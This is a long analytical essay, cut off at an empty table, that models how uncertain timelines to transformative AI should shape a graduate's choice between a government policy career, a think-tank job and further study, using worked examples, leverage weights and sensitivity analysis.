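The running example so far has used five-year periods and a twenty-year career. A longer version with a constant hazard rate shows the effect of the timeline distribution more clearly. The numbers are again invented. The graduate plans to spend thirty years in government and never leaves early. A junior post has a rank value of 1, a middle post 5 and a senior post 30.

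She spends her first five years in a junior post, so her expected yearly impact is 1. For the next seven years she has a 60% chance of holding a middle post and otherwise remains junior:

0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 1 = 3.4

After twelve years she has a 15% chance of holding a senior post, a 45% chance of a middle one and a 40% chance of a junior one:

0.15 × 30 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.40 × 1 = 7.15

If transformative AI never arrived, the career would be worth 5 × 1 + 7 × 3.4 + 18 × 7.15 = 157.5 units.

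Suppose first that she plans for AI to arrive in exactly ten years, her median estimate. She gets 1 unit a year for five years and 3.4 units a year for the other five, for a total of 22 units. Dividing by ten years gives a break-even rate of 2.2 units a year.

Now suppose she uses a constant hazard rate with the same ten-year median. The yearly chance of no arrival is then 0.933 (the tenth root of 0.5), so the hazard rate is 6.7%. The ten-year median is close to Ord's view in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview, that transformative AI is probably a decade away.

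She calculates the expected number of working years in each stage by adding the probabilities that AI has not arrived by the start of each year. For the first five years, that is 1 + 0.933 + 0.871 + 0.812 + 0.758, or 4.37. She then multiplies this total by the expected yearly impact to get the stage's contribution.

| Stage | Expected yearly impact | Expected working years before AI arrives | Contribution | Share of total |
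|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 1 | 4.37 | 4.4 | 9% |
| Years 6–12 | 3.4 | 4.06 | 13.8 | 27% |
| Years 13–30 | 7.15 | 4.63 | 33.1 | 65% |
| **Whole career** | – | **13.07** | **51.3** | **100%** |

The break-even rate is 51.3 / 13.07, or about 3.9 units a year. The decisive-moment model gives the same rate because the hazard rate is constant. If a think-tank job would give her 3 units a year, she should turn it down if she plans using the full distribution, but take it if she plans for a fixed deadline.

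About 65% of the value comes after year twelve, although she has only a 44% chance of reaching that point before AI arrives. Senior posts contribute 41% of the total, even though she has only a 15% chance of holding one in her last eighteen years.

### Why the median undervalues this career

Sorting the same 51.3 units by when AI arrives shows where the deadline goes wrong.

| When AI arrives | Probability | Average impact of the career if so | Contribution |
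|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 50% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Years 11–30 | 37.5% | 73.9 | 27.7 |
| After year 30, or never | 12.5% | 157.5 | 19.7 |

The fixed deadline gives 22 units, which is too high for the half of futures where AI arrives within ten years and much too low for the other half. The errors don't cancel, because she can lose at most 22 units if AI arrives before the deadline, but she gains 64 if it arrives ten years after the deadline and 135.5 if it never arrives.

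Using the average instead of the median reduces the error but doesn't remove it. She can expect about 13 working years before AI arrives, and a fixed deadline at 13 years gives a break-even rate of 2.8. If yearly impact rises throughout a career, using the expected number of working years as a fixed deadline underestimates the career's value, because each extra year is worth more than the one before it. If impact were the same every year, the choice of distribution wouldn't affect the break-even rate.

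The error from using the median is less predictable. The median usually undervalues a career with rising impact when the distribution has a long late tail, as most published forecasts do, but it can also overvalue one. Suppose that AI has a 49% chance of arriving after exactly one year and a 51% chance of arriving after exactly ten. The median is still ten years, so using it as the deadline still gives 2.2 units a year. The full calculation gives 11.7 units over an expected 5.6 years, or 2.1 units a year. The median overvalues the career here because it leaves out the chance of early arrival, and there is no late tail to offset that.

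A person who doesn't want to build a yearly model can get close to its result with three dates. Todd now plans this way, with scenarios that run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, according to Qureshi's interview. In the running example, we can replace the distribution with three equally likely dates, after 3, 10 and 26 years, which are roughly the middles of its early, central and late thirds. The career is worth 3 units in the early case, 22 in the central and 128.9 in the late. The average is 51.3 units over an average of 13 years, which again gives a break-even rate of 3.9. The match is partly luck, but unlike a single date, three dates account for the rise in impact.

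### What a delay costs her

The graduate can use the same numbers to decide whether to study first. If she starts a year late, gets every promotion a year late and retires on the original date, she loses 8.4% of her expected impact. The hazard rate accounts for 6.7 percentage points of this, and the lost final year accounts for the rest. With a fixed deadline in ten years, she would lose a year worth 3.4 of her 22 units, or 15%. So assuming a fixed deadline makes her undervalue a government career and overestimate how much she has to hurry.

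She loses much less if the year of study counts towards promotion. If she enters at the point she would have reached after a year in government, she loses only her first junior year, which is 1 unit out of 51.3, or 2%.

The gap widens for a six-year PhD. If she still has to start at the bottom afterwards, the career keeps 57% of its expected value, and the PhD has to make her 1.75 times as effective to be worthwhile. If she enters with the same chances of each rank that she would have had after six years in government, the career keeps 87%, and the PhD has to make her only 15% more effective. Before she applies, she should find out which posts people with that degree got when they entered government, and how long people without it took to reach the same posts.

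## Weighting periods by how much decisions and individual work matter in them

An official's work may still matter after transformative AI arrives, since governments could face some of their hardest choices about AI then. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin therefore weights each period by its share of the important decisions (its decision importance) and by the leverage of work done in it.

### When the important decisions come

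tlevin thinks that people have probably made some of the important decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after someone builds AI that could cause human extinction, either by overpowering people or by giving them new weapons. If humanity survives that, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and protect civilisation. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested, as tlevin vaguely remembers it, that forecasters should try to date "the crucial year". But tlevin thinks the important decisions could take much more or much less than a year.

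Greenblatt's estimates show how far the timing of important decisions can differ from a capability forecast. His median for automated AI research is early 2031, but tlevin reports a conversation in which Greenblatt put only 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. So he expects 60% of that importance to fall after 2032, when AI research will probably have been automated for some time.

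A career model can use such figures directly. For each period k, let D(k) be its decision importance, L(k) the leverage of work done in it, and u(k) the person's expected rank value:

EV = Σₖ D(k) × L(k) × u(k)

The break-even rate is this total divided by the sum of D(k) × L(k). If leverage is the same in every period, both basic formulas are special cases. The accumulation model makes a year's importance proportional to the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, and the decisive-moment model uses the chance that it arrives that year.

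The formula assumes that work affects only decisions made in the same period, which is often false in policy. If an aide drafts a bill in 2028 and Congress passes it in 2030, her work should count toward the later period.

### A master's degree in 2027 and 2028

tlevin applies these ideas to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more impactful in each later year until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that. Apart from this, her impact stays the same from year to year.

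Suppose first that she treats a median of the end of 2033 as a deadline. If she takes the job, she gets seven years of work before transformative AI. If she takes the degree, she gets five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven years in the job, so the two options tie.

When tlevin replaces the median with a probability for each four-year period, roughly matching presidential terms, the degree comes out barely ahead. Counting expected working years before arrival shows why the result is so close. With the degree, she loses all of those years in 2027–2028 and adds 40% to those in 2029–2036, so the degree comes out ahead only if the later period contains more than 2.5 times as many as the earlier one.

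| Assumption about arrival | Expected working years, 2027–2028 | Expected working years, 2029–2036 | Gain from the degree (40% of the later years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example's original distribution | 1.9 | 5.5 | 2.2 | Degree wins narrowly |
| Constant hazard rate, median at the end of 2033 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1.9 | Tie |
| Constant hazard rate of 15%, close to Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research | 1.85 | 3.5 | 1.4 | Degree loses |

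Weighting periods by Greenblatt's decision importance reverses the result of using his capability forecast. With the degree, she loses the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, which is 18. tlevin describes this as a more decisive win, although the net gain is only 3 points out of 100. The only difference between the two calculations is that this one doesn't assume her work stops being useful once AI research is automated.

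Weighting by leverage then reverses the result again. tlevin weights work in timelines before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily as work in 2029–2036.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
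| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The degree still gains her 18 points but now loses her 45, so it reduces her total impact by about 26%. tlevin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

There is very little evidence for the multipliers. tlevin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and says they may be totally wrong. tlevin probably won't return to a master's degree after a four-year leave of absence, but doesn't advise everyone to avoid one.

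### How much leverage it takes to reverse the result

The degree gains 18 points but loses 15 points multiplied by the leverage of work before 2029, so it stops being worthwhile once that leverage exceeds 1.2. At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double her later impact to break even, instead of raising it by 40%.

This depends heavily on assuming she would be as useful in her first two years as in later ones. A new legislative aide who answers phones and opens mail is clearly less useful than she would be later. The next table shows how much the degree would need to raise her later impact if her early work were worth less.

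| Leverage before 2029 | If she is fully useful at once | If she is half as useful at first | If she is a third as useful at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 167% | 83% | 56% |

With a leverage of 3, a degree worth 40% is the worse choice if she would be half as useful at first, and the better choice if she would be a third as useful. She can find out which fraction is closer by asking people two years into such jobs what they have done so far, which is much easier than estimating the leverage of a whole period.

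The example probably undervalues the degree for two reasons. First, some of the importance assigned to decisions before 2029 may belong to decisions made before January 2027, which she can't affect either way. If that accounts for 3 of the 15 points, the break-even leverage rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Second, the multiplier is meant for timelines in which AI arrives early, but the example applies it to calendar years. Some decisions made in 2028 will matter in worlds where AI arrives in 2040, and those shouldn't get triple weight. If they make up 5 of the 15 points, she gives up 35 points instead of 45 by doing the degree, and it has to raise her later impact by 78% instead of 100%.

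She may be able to study part-time while working in a policy job. At a leverage of 3, she would break even if she kept 60% of her impact in 2027–2028 and still got the full 40% benefit afterwards, which might be possible with a part-time degree.

The 40% also does not show the effect of the degree on rank. In the thirty-year version of the running example, a middle post is worth five times as much as a junior one. If half of the graduates enter a middle post in 2029 and stay there until 2036, while the others start at the bottom, then with a leverage of 3 before 2029 the gain in 2029–2036 equals the loss in 2027–2028. If more than half get a middle post, the degree is the better choice even with tlevin's weights.

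### The case for higher leverage early on

tlevin takes two arguments from Greenblatt. The first is *neglectedness*. If AI takes longer to arrive, many more people will work on its risks, including world leaders, and existing projects will have time to succeed, so one more person makes less difference. The other is *tractability*, or how easy it is to make progress. If AI comes soon, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, what techniques they will use and who will be in power.

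Ord made a related point in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He calls people *nearsighted* about the future because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone may spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

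In 2014 this was a reason to wait, because he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. For someone deciding in 2026, the same argument favours preparing for AI to arrive early. An aide can write rules for the AI companies that exist now, but she can only guess which companies will matter in 2040.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a formula for neglectedness. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it should raise the chance of solving it by about the same amount. The value of one extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. If people do ten times as much work in late-arrival scenarios, an extra unit is worth a tenth as much there.

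Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that:

value of early work / value of late work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (late total work / early total work)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought early arrival much less likely than later arrival (a median estimate of 0.22), but they thought current work would be more relevant to it (1.5) and far fewer people would have worked on it (10). Multiplying these medians gives 3.3, so by their estimates direct work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work on later arrival.

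The result is fragile because estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. If the other two medians are kept, early work is less than half as valuable as late work with a ratio of 1.4, and ten times as valuable with a ratio of 30. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

We can use the same rule to check tlevin's multiplier of 3. The middle of 2027–2028 is five years before the middle of 2029–2036. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which includes many people working on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If the total work on AI risk grows at that rate, it will be 1.6 to 3.1 times as large after five years. A multiplier of 3 is therefore at the top of the range if neglectedness is the only reason for it. Even 1.6 is above the break-even leverage of 1.2, so the degree is the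 worse choice at either growth rate if she would be fully useful from her first day.

### The case for higher leverage later

Ord listed three kinds of work that people should do early because they make later work more productive: changing a movement's direction, improving one's own abilities, and recruiting people or raising money. He also mentioned research that must be done in sequence, a point Todd later made too, but he was least sure how much this mattered.

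A policy career fits Ord's list well. He counts education and gaining political influence as self-improvement, and he thinks flexible resources such as influence and money largely avoid the problem of nearsightedness. A senior official can work on whatever AI problem proves most urgent in 2035, whereas a technique designed for the AI systems of 2026 may be obsolete by then. But Ord wrote when the median forecast for human-level AI was 2040. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years has much less time to use the influence she builds.

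Cotton-Barratt built a second model for work that makes a field grow. It assumes that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work in every later year, so early work keeps adding to later work for as long as the field grows. Counting only these growth effects, work on late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

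In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought adds that longer timelines leave more time to work out what to do. Researchers have publicly analyzed some threats, such as AI-assisted coups, in detail only in the last few years. Progress may also be slower after AI research is automated, which would give institutions more warning and let them use AI to solve the problems it creates.

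Both sides therefore use growth as an argument, and they disagree partly about whose leverage to measure. A community that grows by 20% a year can do more in total in 2035 than in 2027, which matters to a funder deciding when to spend. A single worker in 2035 is a smaller part of that effort, so growth in other people's work lowers her leverage. Gains in her own rank and skills raise her impact, but u(k) already includes these gains, so adding them to later leverage would count them twice.

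Leverage also depends on which arrival times other people are preparing for. Ord suggests in a 2026 essay that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than only hedging against it. If he is right, one more person preparing for late arrival may be worth more than neglectedness alone would imply. tlevin isn't sure that the field's current balance is far from what the leverage weights imply, which gives a newcomer little reason to lean strongly either way.

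### Whether the future is worth more on longer timelines

Preventing a disaster is worth more if things go well afterwards. Forethought therefore splits the value of work against *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people, into two factors:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

The research note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). Mia and Will each estimated how well the future would go in each case, assuming no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people whose values are good enough, and avoiding later failures to reflect or cooperate.

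| Timeline | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short (2027) | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| Medium (2035) | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| Long (2045) | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two estimates of how good the future will be on short timelines differ about fivefold, but both are higher on medium timelines, by 29% and 54%. Short timelines do worse than medium ones mainly because rapid progress could let a handful of people seize power, and long timelines do worse mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to lead. The table gives the product of Mia's four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, but it is 0.16. Correcting this would reduce the advantage of medium over long timelines from 93% to about 75%.

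On these figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point on medium timelines would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short ones to do as much good. If tlevin's multiplier of 3 refers only to reducing risk, we can divide it by the unrounded ratios, 1.54 and 1.29, to get a leverage of 1.9 to 2.3. The master's degree would then have to raise later impact by 65–78% to be worthwhile, so a 40% increase would still be too small for someone who would be fully useful immediately.

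These estimates are too weak to settle the matter. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. But even if the estimates change, comparing risk reductions alone leaves out half of the calculation.

The result also depends on which problem a person works on. Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, and that direct work is strongest towards the short end of that range. Work on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups or improving public debate, probably has the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years, because it helps only if no takeover happens, which is more likely when AI arrives late. For an official who wants to work on those problems, the multiplier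 before 2029 could be below 1, which would make a two-year degree look much better.

### What this means for someone who is not yet senior

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start direct work immediately should focus on short timelines. A graduate who enters government in 2027 doesn't fit that description. A committee aide with ten years' experience might have three times as much leverage in 2028 as later, while the graduate will still be learning how her office works. In the same note, Forethought says that supporting candidates for junior offices is more valuable on 2035 or 2045 timelines, because the candidates can use those offices as stepping stones. A junior government job is valuable for the same reason.

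For the thirty-year career in the running example, Greenblatt's decision importance and equal leverage give a break-even rate of 3.8 units a year, with the decisions after 2036 spread evenly over ten years. This is close to the 3.9 from the constant hazard rate. Replacing equal leverage with tlevin's leverage weights lowers the rate to 2.3, because 44% of the weight then falls in the two years when she holds a junior post worth 1 unit. A think-tank job worth 3 units a year would therefore be worse than government with equal leverage but better with tlevin's weights.

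The think-tank job is better only if it gives her 3 units a year from the start. A new researcher may also need a year or two to become useful, and before 2029 that delay would reduce the value of her work as much at a think tank as in government.

Later leverage may differ between government and other work too. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to control AI projects on longer timelines, and warns that the AI safety community would then find it harder to reach the people in charge. That could help someone who has spent those years rising through government, since she might be one of the people in charge or work for one. But her influence also depends on which country leads. Will puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95% on short timelines, 80% on medium ones and 50% on long ones. If a US official mattered only when the United States led, her leverage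 on long timelines would be just over half what it is on short ones.

She can also rely less on any one estimate by choosing work that stays useful if she is wrong. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at early arrival also builds a group of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. tlevin also considers a master's degree fairly flexible, because it is useful in most futures where AI has not arrived by 2029. Research designed for a distant scenario is riskier, since it loses the extra leverage of working on a neglected problem and may rest on wrong guesses about who will build AI and how.

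### If a few short windows carry most of the impact

Even with weights for decision importance and leverage, the formula treats impact as steady within each period, but policy often changes in bursts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020, governments did things within weeks that had been politically impossible. If AI policy works the same way, most of a career's impact may come from a few short windows that nobody can reliably predict.

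Unpredictable windows do not by themselves change an expected-value calculation. Suppose that five windows open at random times over ten years, and that each lets a well-placed person achieve 10 units of value, for an average of 5 units a year. If she spent two of those years studying, she would miss one window on average and lose 10 units, the same as if she produced a steady 5 units a year. The range of outcomes is much wider, though, because she has a 33% chance of missing no windows and a 26% chance of missing two or more.

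The calculation changes if people can roughly predict when a window will open. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expects a brief opening for US policy right after the 2026 midterm elections, followed by political chaos once the primaries begin. If so, much of the importance of decisions made before 2029 would fall in a few months around the start of 2027. The graduate is unlikely to use that opening whatever she chooses, because she would have only just started her job. A window that early strengthens the case for someone who already works in Congress to stay there, but it is only a weak argument against a newcomer getting a degree.

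Suppose also that she needs a year in policy work, or a degree, before she can contribute when a window opens. If she starts work in January 2027, she is ready for the windows of 2028. If she studies first, she is ready in January 2029. By studying, she then misses one year of windows she could have used, instead of two. If the 15 points of decision importance before 2029 are spread evenly across the two years, this doubles the break-even leverage from 1.2 to 2.4.

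Windows may also make rank less important. COVID-19 gave influence to long-time biosecurity specialists, and also to people with no special preparation who were in the right place and reacted quickly. Many narrow subjects in AI policy are only a few years old, so a junior aide who has mastered one may know more about it than anyone else in the building. If that raised the value of a junior post from 1 to 3, her break-even rate with tlevin's weights would rise from 2.3 to 3.8. But a junior researcher outside government would have the same advantage, so she would have to raise the value of the think-tank job too.

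The historical evidence for windows is biased because people remember the crises in which governments acted and forget both the crises in which little changed and the quiet years when officials drafted plans that others later used. A model that gives quiet years no value would therefore undervalue ordinary policy work. A safer model divides the impact between steady work and windows, for instance half to each, and then adjusts the share for windows by how likely she is to be in a position to act.

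If windows matter a great deal, she should also value being able to move quickly. A student can take leave when an opening appears, as tlevin's four-year absence from a master's shows, but someone who has turned down a government job may wait months for another. Before she enrols, she can ask whether the university allows leave at short notice and whether an office would take her halfway through the degree. If both answers are yes, she would miss only the windows that close before she can leave the degree and start work.

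## Testing which inputs change the verdict

In the thirty-year version of the running example, the government career has a break-even rate of 3.9 units a year, so it beats a think-tank job worth 3. That verdict depends on ten guesses: two promotion dates, three chances of holding a rank, the values of middle and senior posts compared with a junior one, the hazard rate, the retirement date, and the assumption that the graduate never leaves early. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing such inputs to see which matter.

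### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others at their base values and recalculate the result. In *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a methods paper for the US health department, Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021) call this the most common way to find the inputs with the biggest effect on a result. The table shows the results of halving and doubling each of five inputs. When the chance of a senior post changes, the chance of a middle one changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

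| Input | Base value | Break-even rate if halved | Break-even rate if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of senior rank after year 12 | 15% | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Value of a senior post | 30 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Value of a middle post | 5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Value of a junior post | 1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Median arrival time | 10 years | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Only the shorter median brings the rate below 3. The value of a middle post matters slightly more than the value of a senior one, because she is far more likely to hold a middle post and reaches it seven years sooner. Middle posts provide 44% of the career's expected value and senior posts 41%.

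The example assumes that she has no chance of leaving government before she retires, and halving or doubling zero can't test that assumption. If she instead has a 3% chance of leaving each year, and her work afterwards counts as zero, the break-even rate falls to 2.6 and the think tank becomes the better choice. If she is equally likely to leave the think tank, the rate is 3.4 and government is still the better choice.

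The same percentage change also isn't equally plausible for every input. She can probably estimate the value of a junior post to within a third by asking people who hold one, but her figure for a senior post could be wrong by a factor of five. It is better to test each input over the range she considers plausible. Baxter and colleagues describe a study of protective clothing for firefighters that did this. It varied the reduction in injuries and deaths from 5% to 20% and the clothing's market share from 3% to 10%, and these two inputs caused most of the uncertainty about the net benefits.

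A more serious weakness is that two changes can reverse the verdict together even if neither does so alone. If the median arrival time is seven years instead of ten, the break-even rate is 3.4. If the chance of senior rank is 7.5%, it is 3.3. Government still comes out ahead in each case, but with both changes the rate is 2.9 and it loses. Favorable changes also reinforce each other. Doubling the chance of a senior post adds 1.3 to the rate and doubling its value adds 1.6, but doubling both adds 4.5, because the formula multiplies the chance by the value.

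*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses a geometric proof, introduced in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, to show how much this test leaves out. Each input is one dimension of a cube, with the base case at the centre. Moving one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a ball that just touches the cube's faces. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten, the number in the graduate's model, it fills only a quarter of one percent.

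Methodologists disagree about how many inputs to vary at once. Baxter and colleagues think sensitivity analysis works best with one or a few inputs at a time, since it is then clear what caused each change. Saltelli and colleagues consider the one-at-a-time test perfunctory unless the model is linear, which a career model isn't. The test is still a good way to choose which inputs to investigate, though a poor way to decide whether the verdict is robust.

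### Finding where the verdict flips

The second test works backwards from the verdict. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, defines a *switching value* as the value an input would have to reach for an option to stop being worthwhile. It requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with an initial cost of £2 million and a net benefit of £582,000. The project stops being worthwhile if the initial cost rises by 29%, to £2.58 million. Equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect, and the worst scenario in the example raises them by only 40%. The initial cost therefore deserves more attention, if a 29% overrun is plausible.

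For the graduate, the verdict flips when the break-even rate falls to 3.

| Input | Base value | Value at which government and the think tank tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of senior rank after year 12 | 15% | 4.5% |
| Value of a senior post | 30 | 12.6 |
| Median arrival time | 10 years | 5.5 years |
| Yearly chance of leaving government, if she would never leave the think tank | 0% | Just under 2% |
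| Value of the think-tank job | 3 | 3.9 |

The chance of senior rank has to fall by more than two-thirds to change the verdict. That margin is less comfortable than it looks if "senior" means the Senior Executive Service. The average federal employee in Washington has only about a 5% chance of entering it at any point in twenty years, so even 4.5% is probably better than average.

A switching value is useful when she can't estimate an input but can tell whether it is above or below that value. For example, she may not know how much a senior post is worth but be confident that it is worth more than 13 junior ones. In *Breaking Bad?*, a critique of such tests, the law professor Farber (2014) argues that someone too uncertain to give a best estimate may be no better at setting an upper or lower limit.

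Farber also warns against asking only whether a harm is more likely than not to pass the break-even point. Even if the harm is probably too small to justify a regulation, a small chance that it is very large can make the regulation worth its cost. The graduate can make the same mistake. Government turns out better than the think tank only if transformative AI takes at least 13.7 years. On her constant hazard rate, there is a 61% chance that it arrives sooner, so she will probably wish she had chosen the think tank. Government still has the higher expected value, because it is ahead by up to 67.5 units when AI comes late and behind by at most 10 when AI comes early.

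### Varying the inputs together

The third test is *Monte Carlo simulation*. She gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates the result and repeats this many times. According to Baxter and colleagues, US agencies commonly use 10,000 repetitions. HM Treasury recommends the method for expensive, risky proposals with several very uncertain inputs.

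Suppose the median arrival time, the chance of senior rank and the value of a senior post are each equally likely to be half or double their base values. This version has only eight combinations, few enough to print.

| Median arrival time | Chance 7.5%, value 15 | Chance 7.5%, value 60 | Chance 30%, value 15 | Chance 30%, value 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 10.6 |

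Changing these three inputs one at a time gave rates from 2.8 to 5.5. Changing them together gave rates from 2.3 to 10.6, and the think tank was the better option in three of the eight cases.

Counting wins ignores their size, though, so it isn't the right way to choose. The average career in the table is worth 66.4 units over 13.3 expected working years, which gives a break-even rate of 5.0. This is well above the base rate of 3.9 because each doubling adds more than a halving removes. If she thinks a halving is twice as likely as a doubling, the rate falls to 3.8. A simulation therefore needs good input distributions as well as plausible ranges. Baxter and colleagues warn that it can otherwise give a false sense of rigour.

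Simulation can also show how much each input contributes to the variance of the results. One standard measure, which Saltelli and colleagues explain, is the average fraction by which that variance would fall if the input were known. In the table, this fraction is 30% for the value of a senior post, 24% for the arrival time and 22% for the chance of senior rank. The remaining 24% of the variance comes from interactions between inputs, which testing one input at a time misses.

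Estimating the effect of rare outcomes by random draws takes many repetitions. If she also draws the arrival date at random, and AI has a 5% chance of never arriving, that outcome could easily come up two or nine times in 100 draws, and the result would vary with it. She can avoid this by drawing only the uncertain inputs and using the exact formula for the arrival date in each repetition.

### The same median with different tails

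All the tests so far change the median and keep the hazard rate constant. The next one keeps the median at four years and changes only the shape of the distribution. AI arrives on average halfway through a year, so from here on the year of arrival counts as half a year of work. This does not change the break-even rate when the hazard rate is constant.

| Timeline distribution with a median of four years | Accumulation model | Decisive-moment model |
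|---|---|---|
| AI arrives after exactly four years | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant hazard rate of 16% a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% chance of no arrival in the thirty-year career, and a constant hazard rate in the other 80% of futures | 4.1 | 1.9 |

In the accumulation model, changing only the distribution's shape moves the rate from 1.0 to 4.1, a larger change than any in the first table. A graduate who expects AI in about four years should take the think-tank job under the first two distributions and the government job under the third.

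The late tail causes the difference. If AI never interrupts the career, it is worth 157.5 units, so a 20% chance of that contributes 31.5 units. The other 80% of futures contribute 6.2. About 84% of the expected value therefore comes from the 20% of futures that fall far beyond the four-year median.

A much smaller tail is enough to change the verdict. With a 5% chance of no arrival during the career, the break-even rate is 3.0, which ties with the think tank. With a 10% chance, the rate is 3.4, and 62% of the value comes from the cases with no arrival. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that arrival is more than 25 years away, which is consistent with a tail of about this size. The choice of job depends on whether the chance is above or below 5%, and few people could say whether their own figure is 3% or 8%.

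Forecasts of AI timelines often leave out the late end of the distribution, which can contain most of the value of a government career. An 80% interval, for example, excludes the latest 10%. HM Treasury notes that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes.

### Why the two models disagree about the late tail

On the last distribution, the decisive-moment model gives 1.9 instead of the accumulation model's 4.1. The 20% of futures in which AI never interrupts the career are the most valuable in the accumulation model, but they add nothing in the decisive-moment model because they have no decisive moment.

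With a constant hazard rate, the two models agree because a(t) is always the same fraction of S(t). This is also true within the 80% of futures where AI does arrive, and both models give 1.9 there. The accumulation model also includes the other 20% of futures, where she averages 5.25 units a year for thirty years. Those futures contain 65% of her expected working years, which raises the rate to 4.1. Each year without AI makes it more likely that she is in the 20%, so the hazard rate over all futures falls from 17% in the first year to under 4% in the thirteenth, and the chance of a decisive moment becomes small just as she reaches senior rank.

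Testing only the inputs would miss this. *Uncertainty Of Modeling* (2012), from ISPOR, a society for health economists, quotes Milton Weinstein, who thinks examining uncertainty about a model's structure is as essential as examining uncertainty about its inputs. The graduate should therefore calculate both versions.

If she believes both kinds of impact are real, she can ask how many ordinary years at a given rank are worth as much as holding that rank when AI arrives. On the last distribution, government beats the think tank by 9.9 units in the accumulation model and loses by 0.88 in the decisive-moment model. So government stays ahead unless holding the post when AI arrives is worth more than about eleven ordinary years. Someone who drafts routine procurement rules would probably give a much lower number, while someone who hopes to advise a president during a crisis might give a higher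 one.

*Policy career planning* says a handful of policy windows will produce most of a career's impact, and advises people to prepare broadly and stay close to where windows open. This supports the decisive-moment model only if most of the windows open around the time AI arrives. Even then, the model shouldn't give zero value to a career that ends before AI arrives, because a law she helped write may still be in force ten years after she retires.

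### What limits the late tail

The chance that AI arrives very late can add only limited value, because she will retire. The career is worth no more if AI takes 200 years than if it takes thirty. Her retirement date therefore matters a great deal. On the distribution with the 20% tail, retiring after twenty years instead of thirty lowers the break-even rate from 4.1 to 3.2.

Her work may also have less leverage if AI comes late. Ord's essay for Forethought describes how different the world could be by 2035. Other companies might lead, perhaps after a crash has ruined today's leaders, and China might have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. Expertise in today's companies and rules would then be worth less. More people would also be working on AI by then, which is the main reason the master's example gave work after 2036 a third of the normal weight.

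If she counts the 20% of futures without AI at one-third of their value for both jobs, those futures contribute 10.5 units instead of 31.5, and the break-even rate falls from 4.1 to 3.2. Government stays ahead as long as that weight is above about 27%. But if she also retires after twenty years, the rate falls to 2.6 and the think tank comes out ahead. She should test these two changes together, because both reduce the value of the same futures.

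### What the early tail does

To compare the tails directly, we can move 20% of the base distribution's probability either to AI arriving after exactly two years or to AI not arriving during the career.

| Distribution | Accumulation model | Decisive-moment model |
|---|---|---|
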